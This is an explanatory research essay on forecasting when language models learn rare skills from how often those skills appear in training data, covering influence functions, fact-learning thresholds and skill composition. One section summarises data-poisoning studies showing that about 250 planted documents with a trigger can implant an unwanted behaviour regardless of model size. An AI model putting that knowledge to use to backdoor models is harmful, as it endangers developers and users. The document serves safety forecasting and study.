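Researchers can try to work backwards from a model's answer to find the relevant training text, instead of deciding in advance which text is relevant. The ideal method would remove one document, retrain the model and see how the answer changes, but doing this for millions of documents would take too much compute. Influence functions estimate the change without retraining.

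The calculation starts with a gradient, which lists how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. Researchers compute one gradient for the model's answer and one for each training document. If the two point the same way, training on the document also made the answer more probable. The score is

influence = g(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(document),

where each g is a gradient and H, the Hessian, describes how steeply the training loss curves in each direction. Dividing by the curvature is necessary because the same push moves the parameters further along a flat direction than along a steep one. For a large model H is far too big to compute, so every practical method approximates it.

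Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied the method to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they ranked 5 million documents by their influence on answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical questions. For the factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero, although the 5 million documents contained answers to many of the individual steps.

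The documents that influenced the mathematical answers tended to show a method. For questions about the slope of a line, the top 100 documents included code or formulas for calculating slopes in 16 of 20 cases with the smaller model and in all 20 with the larger. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, even when the numbers differed. This is good evidence that a forecaster should count demonstrations of the method rather than occurrences of particular answers when the skill is a procedure. For software vulnerabilities, that would favour counting worked analyses over lists of known flaws.

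The method still does not produce a frequency. Ruis and colleagues found that influence falls as a power law with rank, so the ranking has no natural cutoff for relevance. Ranking the whole training set for one question would take about as much computation as pre-training, so they used a sample of 2.5 billion tokens. They acknowledge that the most influential documents could be rare ones outside the sample, though they consider this unlikely.

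Later work casts doubt on the scores themselves. Sindlinger and colleagues used their retrained models to select facts and grammatical patterns that a model had learned only when the relevant sentences were in the training data, then checked whether influence functions could find those sentences. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten results had the right pattern, but for facts, at most 35% named both entities. With one common approximation on the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top results for facts named only one of the two.

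Some of these apparent misses may be useful evidence, since "The boy hurt his knee" could well help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself". But *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the measured effects of removing the documents or giving them more weight. Researchers can therefore use influence functions to help choose what kind of text to count, but not yet to do the counting.

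### Inferring frequency from a model's representations

Outsiders often have a model's weights but not its training data. Because models represent common relations more simply, Merullo and colleagues tried to estimate frequencies from the weights. A model represents a name such as "Arcturus" as a long list of numbers. For some relations between names, a single linear formula converts the list for each first name into the list for the matching second name. The researchers fitted such a formula for each relation and measured how often it gave the same answer as the model, and how often it could be used to change the model's answer to another one. They trained a statistical model to predict from these measurements how often a name occurs in the training text.

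For single names in relations that the statistical model was not fitted on, the estimate was within a factor of ten of the true count about 70% of the time. For pairs of names, it was barely better than always guessing the average. When fitted on OLMo, the statistical model also estimated counts of single names in GPT-J's training data, which differs from OLMo's, to within a factor of ten 65% of the time, compared with 31% for guessing the average.

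Some of the errors were very large. The estimate for "Boötes", based on Arcturus, was 974,550 occurrences in GPT-J's training data, which is 346 times the true count. The true count for "Princess Diana" was 27,094, but the estimate was 5,826 when based on Prince William and 131 when based on Prince Harry. The method did worst on relations unlike those it had been fitted on, which would be a serious problem for unusual technical knowledge. Even an accurate count of how often a name is mentioned is a poor substitute for a count of how often a skill is used.

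### Clustering predictions by gradient

Michaud and colleagues tried to identify the quanta directly. They reasoned that if a network uses the same internal machinery for two predictions, the gradients of the two losses should be similar. They computed the gradient of the loss on each of 10,000 tokens, measured the angle between every pair of gradients, and grouped tokens with similar gradients using a standard clustering algorithm. Ideally, each group would correspond to one quantum, and its size would be proportional to how often that quantum is used.

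Computing and comparing gradients takes a lot of compute, so they used the smallest Pythia model, with 19 million parameters. Many of the groups made sense. One contained tokens that continue a numbered sequence, though the numbers differed. Others contained only occurrences of a single token that tends to follow a particular phrase.

They then ranked the groups by size. The power law that fits Pythia's loss implies that group size should fall with rank at a slope of −1.08 on logarithmic axes. They measured a slope of −1.24 between ranks 100 and 1,000. The slope depended on how many groups they told the algorithm to form, so they tried many values and measured the slope along the outer edge of the resulting curves. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is consistent with the prediction but also with many other slopes. When they tried the method on the parity task, where they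 knew the true slope was −1.4, it returned about −1.1.

The choice of tokens is a greater limitation for forecasting. Michaud and colleagues used only tokens on which the model's loss was below 0.1 nats, meaning that it gave the right token a probability above 90%. This was reasonable, because a network that can't make a prediction has no mechanism for it to group. But the method therefore can't measure the frequency of a skill that the network has not yet learned. It also measures frequencies as shares of these low-loss tokens, not of all tokens.

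A sample of 10,000 tokens is also too small for rare skills, since it would most likely contain no uses of a skill that helps with one prediction in ten million. Researchers would need about 100 million tokens to collect ten uses of that skill, and comparing every pair of tokens would require about 10¹⁶ comparisons.

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) describes a newer method that groups tokens by how their loss changes during training. It splits each token's loss into components, some of which drop suddenly even when the total loss falls smoothly. Grouping by total loss found only one simple skill, continuing a noun that spans several tokens, while grouping by components found others too. The method handles predictions that rely on several skills better, but it still requires the record of a training run in which the model acquired those skills.

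### Skills that no model has yet

Of these methods, only corpus search works before any model has the skill, and it requires knowing what to look for. Influence functions need an answer that the model can already give, and the other two methods need the changes that learning makes to a network.

One way to approximate the missing comparison between a network with the skill and one without it is to fine-tune a small model on demonstrations of the skill and count the tokens in the corpus on which its loss falls. This would come closer to the definition of use frequency than any keyword count. However, fine-tuning would also teach the model the vocabulary and style of the demonstrations, so its loss would fall on many tokens where the skill itself doesn't help. A small model might also fail to learn the skill, and the skills of most concern are the ones that small models lack.

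### How an error in frequency affects the forecast

Under the assumptions of the earlier worked example (α = 0.083, with parameters and steps growing together), a forecaster who overestimates a skill's frequency tenfold will underestimate steps by a factor of 10, parameters by a factor of about 8.4 and compute by a factor of about 84. The same calculation gives the effects of the disagreements and errors described above.

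| Source of the error | Frequency | Parameters | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenfold error | 10 times | 8.4 times | 84 times |
| Suryanto and colleagues' count of cybersecurity text against Yu and colleagues' most lenient one | 5.9 times | 5.1 times | 30 times |
| The largest count of cybersecurity text against the smallest | 390 times | 250 times | 96,000 times |
| The estimate for "Boötes" from a model's representations | 346 times | 220 times | 76,000 times |

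If training steps scale as p^−0.81, as in the parity experiment, the tenfold error in p changes the estimated compute by a factor of 54 instead of 84.

These figures assume that the forecaster knows the reference skill's frequency exactly. But the forecast depends on the ratio between the two skills' frequencies, so an error that changes both by the same factor cancels out. If a search for co-occurring names finds only a fifth of the real uses of every fact, the ratio between a common fact and a rare one is still right. Forecasting one fact from another is therefore much safer than, for example, forecasting the ability to find vulnerabilities from the ability to add. However, the Boötes estimate shows that errors can differ greatly even within a single method, and those errors do not cancel.

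The slope of the power law is another source of error, but it affects only the number of parameters. A skill 10,000 times rarer than the reference would need about 4,900 times as many parameters if the slope is the predicted −1.08, since 10,000^(1/1.083) ≈ 4,900, and about 1,700 times as many if it is the −1.24 that Michaud and colleagues measured. An uncertainty of 0.2 on either side of −1.24 gives a range of 600 to 7,000 times as many, a factor of about 12. An error of less than fourfold in the skill's frequency would change the compute forecast by the same factor, and even the two most inclusive counts of cybersecurity text differ by more than that error.

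## Experiments on how often something must appear before a model learns it

Facts are the cleanest way to test whether a rule found on common items also holds for rare ones, because researchers can measure or control how often a fact appears. They can count, with moderate error, its appearances in real training data, or they can invent facts and choose how often each one appears. Nobody can yet do either for a skill such as finding software flaws.

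### Counting facts in real training data

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) measured how much training text supported the answers to questions from two standard quiz collections. They used software to find the names of people, places and things in the text and match different forms of a name to one database entry. For the question "Where was Dante born?", for example, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. Processing 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

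A document can mention both names without stating the fact, so the researchers read 300 of the matching documents. A third contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. The researchers counted both groups when they put the method's precision at about 60%, but it is 33% if only documents that could answer the question count.

BLOOM-176B, the largest model they tested, answered 25% of questions correctly when about ten documents supported the answer and more than 55% when 10,000 did. Accuracy rose gradually, by about 30 percentage points for a thousandfold increase in documents. Each fact could still have a sharp threshold, because averaging over facts with different thresholds, and miscounting the supporting documents for some of them, would smooth the curve.

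Kandpal and colleagues argued that rare facts are not simply harder, because people who had the relevant text in front of them did best on questions about the rarest facts. The researchers also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a web collection called C4. They then picked 100 questions from each tenfold range of supporting document counts, deleted every supporting document (about 30% of C4), and trained a second model on what remained. The second model did much worse on questions that had once had many supporting documents. The two models differed little on questions that had few, because the first had seldom answered them correctly either. The experiment is therefore good evidence that frequency causes learning among common facts, but weak evidence about rare ones.

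Kandpal and colleagues then forecast how large a model would need to be to match the accuracy of people and of a strong specialised system on questions with fewer than 100 supporting documents. They extrapolated from the BLOOM models, whose accuracy on these questions rose almost linearly with the logarithm of their size (R² = 0.98). The paper's introduction puts the required size at one quadrillion parameters (10¹⁵), but its detailed discussion puts it above one quintillion (10¹⁸). Even the smaller figure is nearly 6,000 times the size of BLOOM-176B.

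### How later models did on rare facts

Later tests suggest that this forecast was far too pessimistic, though they used other questions and so check it only indirectly. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, sorted 1,400 factual questions into seven levels of obscurity, according to which of six reference models could answer them. The sixth level holds questions that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered and a model with a trillion parameters did not. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 67.4% of these right. On the seventh level, which none of the reference models could answer, the best models scored 22% to 28%, probably in part through lucky guesses. OpenAI has not published GPT-5.5's size, but Li estimates from its factual knowledge that it has about 4.7 trillion parameters (90% interval 1.5 to 15 trillion), roughly 1/200 of a quadrillion.

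Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real and relevant. For 16 models of known size, the quality of the references, on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly followed

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19),

where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The formula explains 60% of the variation. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. Smith and colleagues estimate that reaching 0.90 on the second topic would take about 50 trillion parameters. (The rounded coefficients above give about 33 trillion.) This is a huge model,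 but 20 times smaller than a quadrillion.

Fitting a straight line probably caused much of the error. In Li's data, accuracy at each level of obscurity follows an S-curve as models grow. Among models with public weights, a tenfold increase in parameters raises accuracy by about 30 points at the fourth level but only 8 at the sixth, where most of these models are still near the bottom of the curve. A line fitted to the bottom of an S-curve will greatly overestimate the model size needed for high accuracy.

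Training sets have also grown, from hundreds of billions of tokens in 2022 to 15 trillion for Meta's Llama 3, so a fact that was rare in BLOOM's data may now appear many more times. This may have helped less than expected, because Li compared 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and found no detectable improvement over time among models of the same size. So Kandpal and colleagues' finding that knowledge of rare facts depends on model size has held up much better than their forecast.

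### Biographies mixed into web text

Studies of finished models can't separate frequency from everything else that makes a fact easy or hard to learn. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) therefore invented hundreds of thousands of people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer. Each time a biography appeared in training, its five sentences were in a new order, with wording drawn from a few templates. They mixed these biographies into ordinary web text and trained models with the Pythia design, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They counted a fact as learned if the model completed a sentence about it exactly.

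The first experiment varied model size while holding the data mixture fixed. Small models learned almost none of the 320,000 biographies. Above a certain size, accuracy climbed quickly to more than 60%, and that size was larger when biographies made up less of the data.

They then held the size fixed and varied the mixture. A model with 70 million parameters scored below 1%, about the level of guessing, when biographies made up between 10% and 25% of the data. Its score rose to 7% at a 30% share, 40% at a 40% share, and 58% at a 45% share. With 410 million parameters and 1.28 million biographies, the change was more abrupt, with accuracy near zero up to a 30% share and about 80% at a 40% share. The loss on the biographies showed similar jumps, so strict scoring did not create the jumps in accuracy.

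To test whether models trained on the poorer mixtures had not seen each biography often enough, Gu and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter model on a 20% mixture for 16 times as long. Each biography then appeared about 3,000 times, but accuracy stayed near zero. On the 40% mixture, about 400 appearances had been enough for 40% accuracy. Similarly, the larger model learned almost nothing from 200 appearances at a 20% share, although it had learned most of the biographies from about 100 at a 40% share.

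This conflicts with the rule that learning time is inversely proportional to frequency. The rule held when biographies made up more than about 40% of the data. Below that, the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy grew much faster. At 25%, the model needed more than 2.9 times as many steps as predicted by a power law fitted to the larger shares.

Whether a model learns the biographies depends on how often each one appears, not on how much biographical text there is in total. With biographies fixed at 20% of the data, the 410-million-parameter model scored 1.2% when that text described 800,000 people and 39.8% when it described 720,000. A biography is about 100 tokens long, so each one appeared about once every 400 million tokens in the first case and about once every 360 million in the second, which is 11% more often.

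### Filling a knapsack

Gu and colleagues explain these thresholds by comparing training to packing a knapsack. A hiker with a weight limit should take the items with the most value per kilogram. Similarly, a model can store only a limited amount of information, and it reaches the lowest total loss by storing whatever lowers the loss most per bit. Biographies compete for space with everything that could improve predictions of web text.

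Suppose a model can store M bits, and its loss on web text follows the usual power law, C + A·M^−α, where C and A are constants. Using one more bit for web text lowers the loss by αA·M^−(α+1), which is the slope of the curve. This gain shrinks as the model grows, because the most useful knowledge goes in first. Using the bit for a fact that comes up in a fraction f of predictions lowers the loss by f bits. Storing the fact is therefore worthwhile only if f exceeds the gain from web text, which gives a threshold frequency of

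f_thres ∝ M^−(α+1).

A fact below this frequency is not worth storing, however long training lasts, because longer training changes neither f nor M. The argument also explains why the change is abrupt. All the biographies in a mixture are equally frequent, so they all become worth storing at about the same point. In natural text, where frequencies vary, models would learn more facts gradually as their size increased, though each fact would still have its own threshold.

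If a model's storage capacity is proportional to its number of parameters N, as earlier experiments suggest, the threshold frequency falls as N^−(α+1). The Quantization Model's parameter rule gives the same exponent through a different derivation. In both accounts, learning the last item reduces the loss by an amount equal to the slope of the loss curve. Evidence for the exponent therefore supports the forecasting rule but doesn't show that knowledge comes in indivisible units.

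The argument assumes that training uses the space as well as possible. Real training only approximates this, and a model whose training stops early may have room left over.

### Testing the exponent

To test the theory directly, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups, with the most common group 1,000 times as frequent as the rarest. Biographies made up 1% of the data. For models of several sizes, they recorded the threshold frequency, at which accuracy first fell below 80% going from the most common group to the rarest. On logarithmic axes, this threshold fell with model size along a straight line with a slope of 1.152. Their fit to the loss on web text gave an α of 0.283, so the theory predicted a slope of 1.283.

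That is fairly close, but the difference grows as facts get rarer relative to the reference fact. For a fact 10,000 times rarer, a slope of 1.152 implies a model about 3,000 times larger, and a slope of 1.283 implies one about 1,300 times larger. Pythia's α of 0.083 implied one about 4,900 times larger. Since estimates of α differ this much, a forecaster should measure the threshold directly where possible instead of deriving it from the loss curve.

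Gu and colleagues' other runs agree less well with the theory. Each biography had to appear about once every 120 million tokens for the 70-million-parameter model to learn it, and about once every 380 million for the 410-million-parameter model. The required frequency therefore fell about threefold for nearly six times the parameters. The measured slope implies an eightfold fall, and the predicted slope implies nearly tenfold. Perhaps the larger model had not trained for long enough to use all its capacity.

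For models trained by companies, the researchers had no counts of how often individual facts appeared in the training data, so they used monthly views of the relevant Wikipedia page instead. Using about 14,000 questions, they found the lowest page popularity above which each model answered 60% correctly. Within the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, this threshold generally fell as model size increased, following a straight line on logarithmic axes, though the slope differed between families. A single line fitted to 30 models also predicted the thresholds of the OLMo models, which were not used in the fit.

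The scatter around that line indicates how accurate such a rule is in practice. Gu and colleagues used the rule in reverse to estimate GPT-4's size from the facts it could recall, and got 514 billion parameters, with a 95% interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion. A forecast of the size at which a model learns facts of a given popularity would be similarly uncertain, by about a factor of six in either direction, even with page views available for every fact.

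The exponent also depends on what the forecaster counts. In Smith and colleagues' formula, a model needs only about twice as many parameters to reach the same quality on a topic with a tenth as many scholarly works. Gu and colleagues' measured slope implies that a model needs more than seven times as many parameters to learn a fact that appears a tenth as often. The two results are compatible, because a new work on a topic mostly adds new facts and only sometimes repeats old ones. But a forecaster who put the number of documents about a topic into Gu and colleagues' law would greatly overestimate the effect of rarity.

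### Procedures as well as facts

Dangerous capabilities consist largely of procedures, and Gu and colleagues tested how models learn two simple procedures. In a collection of mathematical web pages, they replaced every document containing the word "slope" with worked examples of calculating the slope of a line through two points. They mixed this collection into ordinary web text in different proportions and trained models of several sizes. Accuracy on new slope problems stayed low and then rose sharply, both with increasing model size and with an increasing share of mathematical text in the data.

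The models had not just memorised the answers. The coordinates ranged from 0 to 99, which allows about 99 million different problems, and a typical run showed a model fewer than 3.5 million of them. Such a model still got 60% of new problems right. In the second task, finding the largest of 30 numbers, there are 10⁶⁰ possible inputs, and a model with 70 million parameters again reached 60%. (Always answering 99 would have scored 26%.)

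These results make it more plausible that one rule covers both facts and skills, but both procedures are short, and the researchers supplied clean demonstrations in a uniform format. They did not measure how the threshold frequency for either procedure changes with model size, so the only evidence for the exponent comes from experiments on facts.

### How many appearances are enough

If a model has spare capacity, how often a fact appears in its training data should limit whether it learns that fact. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, measured how many appearances are needed by inserting biographies of 20,000 invented people into a billion tokens of web text, each between 1 and 256 times. Their model, which had about 42 million parameters, rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer, and most of the improvement came between about 10 and 100 appearances. Other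 experiments give higher numbers. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, a 2026 study of models with 360 million parameters, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about invented facts rose quickly up to about 300 appearances and levelled off near 1,000.

The number of times a fact must appear can vary even for the same model, depending on how it is trained. Lu and Zhang trained the same model twice, once with the usual 16-bit arithmetic and once with a 4-bit format. The final losses on web text differed by about 2%, but the 4-bit model needed 1.5 times as many appearances to recall the same share of facts. When they compared the models at equal loss, it still needed about 1.2 times as many. A forecaster who calibrates on one training recipe therefore can't assume that the same threshold applies to another, even if the two runs reach nearly the same loss.

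The threshold is not strict for individual facts in natural text either. *LMEnt* (2025) counts mentions by identifying entities instead of matching strings of text, which should be more accurate. Its models generally recalled frequent facts better, but they learned 8% of facts with only one to ten mentions and forgot 5.2% of those with more than a thousand. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) argues for measuring accuracy as a function of the number of encounters instead of assuming a single moment of learning.

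### A nearly constant number of documents

Research on data poisoning suggests that whether a model learns something depends on how many times it appears in the training data, rather than on its share of that data. In a poisoning attack, someone plants documents in the training data so that the model later behaves in an unwanted way when its input contains a particular trigger. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make attacks on large models impractical.

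Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The documents taught a simple, easily measured behaviour. The attack did not work with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked about equally well at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

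At first sight this contradicts Gu and colleagues, whose models learned nothing below a certain share. But Souly and colleagues gave larger models more data, about 20 tokens per parameter. If the threshold frequency falls as N^−(α+1) and the data grow in proportion to N, the number of documents at the threshold changes as

N^−(α+1) × N = N^−α,

which is nearly constant when α is small. Between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the number would fall by a factor of 1.6 with the measured slope and 2.4 with the predicted one. An experiment that tried only 100, 250 and 500 documents could easily miss such a change. The main result is thus what the threshold law would lead one to expect, even if share were all that mattered.

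Other runs separate the two explanations better, and in these the attack's success depended on the number of documents rather than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues trained the models with 600 million and 2 billion parameters on half and on twice the standard amount of data, which varied the documents' share fourfold without changing the model's size. The attack worked about equally well. When they fine-tuned an existing model, even 100 times as much clean data barely changed the number of documents needed.

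### Share or count

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Hubble*. They inserted book passages, biographies and test questions up to 256 times into training sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, and trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. When a passage appeared the same number of times in both sets, models memorised it better from the smaller one. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) reports a third pattern in much smaller training sets. Models of a fixed size handled rare words better after training on 100 million words than on 10 million, even when the rare words had appeared equally often. Models trained on so little text are still learning basic grammar, so additional text probably helps them learn from the few examples of each rare word.

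Skill-frequency models can account for much of this, because they contain two separate limits. A model must see an item enough times, and the item must also be frequent enough to deserve its space. If τ is the number of appearances needed, D is the number of training tokens, and a model with N parameters has room only for items that appear at least once every G(N) tokens, it learns an item whose appearances make up a fraction p of all tokens when

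p ≥ max(τ/D, 1/G(N)).

Whether a model learns something depends mainly on how many times it appears when the training data is small for the model's size, because the first term is then larger, and on its share of the data when there is a great deal of data, because the second term is then larger. The experiments differ in this ratio of data to model size. Souly and colleagues' main runs used between 10 and 40 tokens per parameter, Wei and colleagues' smaller model used between 100 and 500, and Gu and colleagues' 70-million-parameter model used more than 450, rising to over 7,000 in the longest run.

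A rough estimate of where the change might come starts from the 410-million-parameter model, which needed each biography to appear about once every 400 million tokens, and applies the measured slope of 1.152. It also assumes that 250 appearances are enough.

| Parameters | Minimum frequency: once every | The count decides below | The share decides above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 400 million tokens | 100 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens |
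| 8 billion | 12 billion tokens | 3 trillion tokens | 3 trillion tokens |
| 1 trillion | 3.2 trillion tokens | 800 trillion tokens | 800 trillion tokens |

On these figures, the limit for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens would be the material's share of the data, and the limit for a trillion-parameter model trained on any existing dataset would be the number of times the material appears. The last row is very uncertain, because it extends the slope to a model more than 2,000 times larger than any used to estimate it. If the threshold fell only as slowly as it did between Gu and colleagues' 70-million and 410-million-parameter models, the limit for a trillion-parameter model would switch from count to share at about 17 trillion tokens, which is within the range of current training runs.

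Limited space probably does not explain all of Wei and colleagues' result either. By this calculation, their 8-billion-parameter model had plenty of room at 500 billion tokens, so the larger dataset should not have made it remember less. Forgetting is another possible cause, because the same number of copies are further apart in a larger dataset. Wei and colleagues also found that models can forget text that stops appearing partway through training, and Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data gradually weakened the behaviour they had planted.

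A safety forecast depends on whether learning a dangerous skill requires a certain share of the training data or a certain number of examples. If share matters, a developer who doubles the amount of ordinary text halves the skill's frequency and may keep it below the threshold. The extra text offers no protection if the number of examples matters, and every new collection of web pages that contains a few more demonstrations brings the model closer to learning the skill. For the largest models, the number seems more likely to matter, and a few hundred clear examples might be enough for something as simple as a fact or a fixed response. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more examples.

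## Skills that depend on other skills or are hard to learn

Facts come close to meeting the first two premises of the forecasting argument. A birth date is a single item, and one invented date is about as hard to learn as another. Finding a flaw in software, however, takes many skills. A model may be unable to learn some of them until it has others, and there is no reason to expect them all to be equally hard.

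### Predictions that rest on one skill or on many

Michaud and colleagues borrowed two terms from genetics. A trait is monogenic if a single gene determines it, as with cystic fibrosis, and polygenic if many genes contribute. They call a prediction monogenic if it depends on one quantum and polygenic if several quanta each improve it. The formulas of the Quantization Model assume that every prediction is monogenic.

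To find out which kind is common in text, they recorded the loss of Pythia models of several sizes on about 10 million tokens that the models had not trained on. The loss on a monogenic prediction should stay level and then drop once, at the size where the model learns the quantum. Some tokens showed this pattern, but for most tokens the loss fell at several sizes. The losses also did not form two clusters, unlike those in the parity experiment, where a network either has solved a subtask or performs at chance. Even the clean drops could be noise, because there was only one training run per size.

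The Quantization Model can accommodate gradual curves by supposing that an ability relies on many quanta. How gradual the curve is depends on where those quanta lie in the order of learning. If an ability relies on ten quanta ranked between 30,000 and 40,000, a network needs only a third more parameters to go from none of them to all ten, and the ability seems to appear suddenly. If the ten are scattered between rank 1,000 and rank 1,000,000, the improvement takes a thousandfold increase in parameters. However, any smooth curve can be approximated by many small steps, and Michaud and colleagues conceded that it might be simpler to model learning as a smooth process.

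Dangerous capabilities probably contain some parts that are nearly monogenic, such as knowing that a certain library function fails to check the length of its input. A complete attack on a computer system is surely not monogenic, but it also differs from a polygenic prediction. Each quantum behind a polygenic prediction lowers the loss a little, so a model with half of them gets part of the benefit, whereas a model that can carry out only half the steps of an attack does not break into the system.

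### A task with ten steps

Suppose an attack has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and errors on different steps are independent. A model that succeeds at each step with probability s then completes the attack with probability s¹⁰. Suppose also that each tenfold increase in training compute quadruples the odds of success on a single step. In the last column of the table, the model can try each step up to three times.

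| Training compute | One step | All ten steps | All ten, with three tries at each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.00001% | 0.08% |
| 10 | 50% | 0.1% | 26% |
| 100 | 80% | 11% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 94% | 55% | 99.8% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 86% | over 99.9% |

Between the second row and the fourth, success on a single step rises from 50% to 94%, while success on the whole attack rises from 0.1% to more than 50%. A developer who tested only complete attacks would have seen almost no successes from the two smallest models. If the model can detect when a step has failed and retry it, the jump occurs at roughly a tenth of the compute. The scale at which the capability appears therefore depends partly on how people use the model, and the training data contain no information about that.

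The steps of a real attack are rarely equally hard. If a model succeeds at each of nine steps 99% of the time, its success rate on the whole attack is about 0.91 times its success rate on the tenth. This case is much easier to forecast because the tenth step's skill determines the timing, so only that skill's frequency in the training data matters.

A forecaster has to choose between the frequency of the combined skills and that of the rarest one. For example, a capability might need two skills that each help with one prediction in 100,000 and a third that helps with one in a million. If the skills occur independently, all three come up together in one prediction in 10¹⁶, and a dataset of 15 trillion tokens most likely contains no such case. A forecaster who used that frequency would conclude that no foreseeable model will have the capability, while one who used the frequency of the rarest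 skill, which is ten billion times higher, would expect it as soon as models learn one-in-a-million skills. The right choice depends on whether a model that has the three skills can combine them without having seen them combined.

### Combinations that the training data do not contain

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, argue that models can do this for most combinations. They take the scaling law for loss as given, without analyzing the network's internals, and add two assumptions. The first is that understanding any passage of text requires k skills, which some unknown process picks independently and at random from a very long list. The second is that multiple-choice questions can test whether a model understands a passage, and that its errors on them closely track its excess loss, which is the loss above the minimum any model could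 reach. They define a model's competence at a skill as the share of questions it gets right on passages that require the skill.

Suppose that a model makes errors on 5% of passages. Because skills are attached to passages at random, random graph theory gives a limit on how many skills can have an error rate far above 5%. To extend the result to pairs of skills, Arora and Goyal join the passages two at a time. A joined passage is about twice as likely to contain an error, but halving the excess loss cancels this increase. If each original passage requires k random skills, a joined passage requires 2k, or k random pairs, so the same calculation applies with pairs in place of single skills. In general, once the excess loss has fallen by a factor of t, combinations of t skills have the guarantee that single skills had before.

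Under the Chinchilla law, increasing both parameters and tokens tenfold roughly halves the excess loss. A model that handles single skills reasonably well should therefore handle pairs equally well after one such increase, sets of four after two, and sets of eight after three. These are lower bounds, so real models could do better.

The training data can contain only a small fraction of these combinations. With 10,000 skills, there are about 4 × 10¹⁴ sets of four. Fifteen trillion tokens make 30 billion passages of 500 tokens. If each passage requires eight skills, it contains 70 sets of four, so all the passages together cover at most 0.5% of the sets. A model that could handle even a tenth of the sets would have learned to handle combinations that were not in its training data.

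The guarantee covers most skills, weighted by how common they are, so any particular rare skill may be an exception. This is the weakest point for forecasting. Arora and Goyal also say that the theory cannot predict how fast the loss falls within a specialised area such as science or coding. The proof joins unrelated passages, so answering every question about a joined passage may only require using the skills separately, whereas an attack requires using them together, with the result of each step feeding into the next.

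Other work makes less generous assumptions. In the model of *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024), a network can combine two skills only if they have occurred together in the training data through enough different pairs of concepts, and more advanced skills need more of these pairs. There is also a direct test, called Skill-Mix, which asks a model to write a short paragraph that demonstrates several given language skills at once. Small models struggled with it, as Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) recount in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*

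The frequency of a dangerous capability's rarest component skill therefore seems a better guide to when the capability will appear than the frequency of the whole combination, but it may give too early a date. A model could have every component skill and still need more scale, or some practice, to use them together.

### Skills that a network learns only after others

Whether a network learns a skill at all can also depend on whether it has learned the simpler skills that make it up. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) extended the parity experiment with tasks that build on one another. In each of four simple tasks, the network must determine whether the number of ones at four particular positions is odd or even. In a composite task, it must do the same for all sixteen positions together. A network that has learned the simple tasks can solve the composite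 one by combining their four answers. Otherwise, it has to find the sixteen relevant positions among 64, and the difficulty of such problems grows exponentially with the number of relevant positions.

Of 40 networks trained on an equal mixture of all five tasks, 27 learned the composite task, typically within 200 million examples. Another 40 were trained on the composite task alone, and none had learned it after two billion examples.

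The frequency rule predicts the opposite, since the task was five times as common in the training data of the networks that failed. Those networks had not been trained on the simple tasks. The researchers call the setting "fairly contrived" and point out that some specialised systems, such as those in self-driving cars, manage without broad training. The experiment shows that dependence can outweigh frequency, but it does not measure how often this happens in language.

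Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, ran a small experiment that separates dependence from difficulty. They trained a network on three equally frequent parity tasks, two that used two positions each and a third that used four. When the third task used the same four positions as the other two, the network began to learn it as soon as it had finished them, but it took much longer when the third task used four different positions. Both versions of the third task had the same frequency and number of positions, so only the overlap can explain the difference. In a simulation of three skills in a chain, where each skill could be learned only after the one before it, the network learned the rarest skill first because the other two depended on it.

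Frequency still influences how a network learns a task. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* describes networks trained on pairs of tasks, a parent and a child, in which the child combines the parent's answer with one more parity. When the child was 1.1 times as common as the parent, the networks learned the parent first. When it was five times as common, they mostly learned the child first, apparently without using the parent. Whether a capability has prerequisites can therefore depend on the mixture of training data.

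### The Domino model and the choice of optimiser

The rule that learning time is proportional to 1/p also depends on the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into changes in the parameters. Liu and colleagues used Adam to train a network on two unrelated parity tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. The rarer task took about twice as long to learn, not the ten times that the rule implies, and the network made rapid progress on it only after finishing the common one. The researchers call this the Domino effect.

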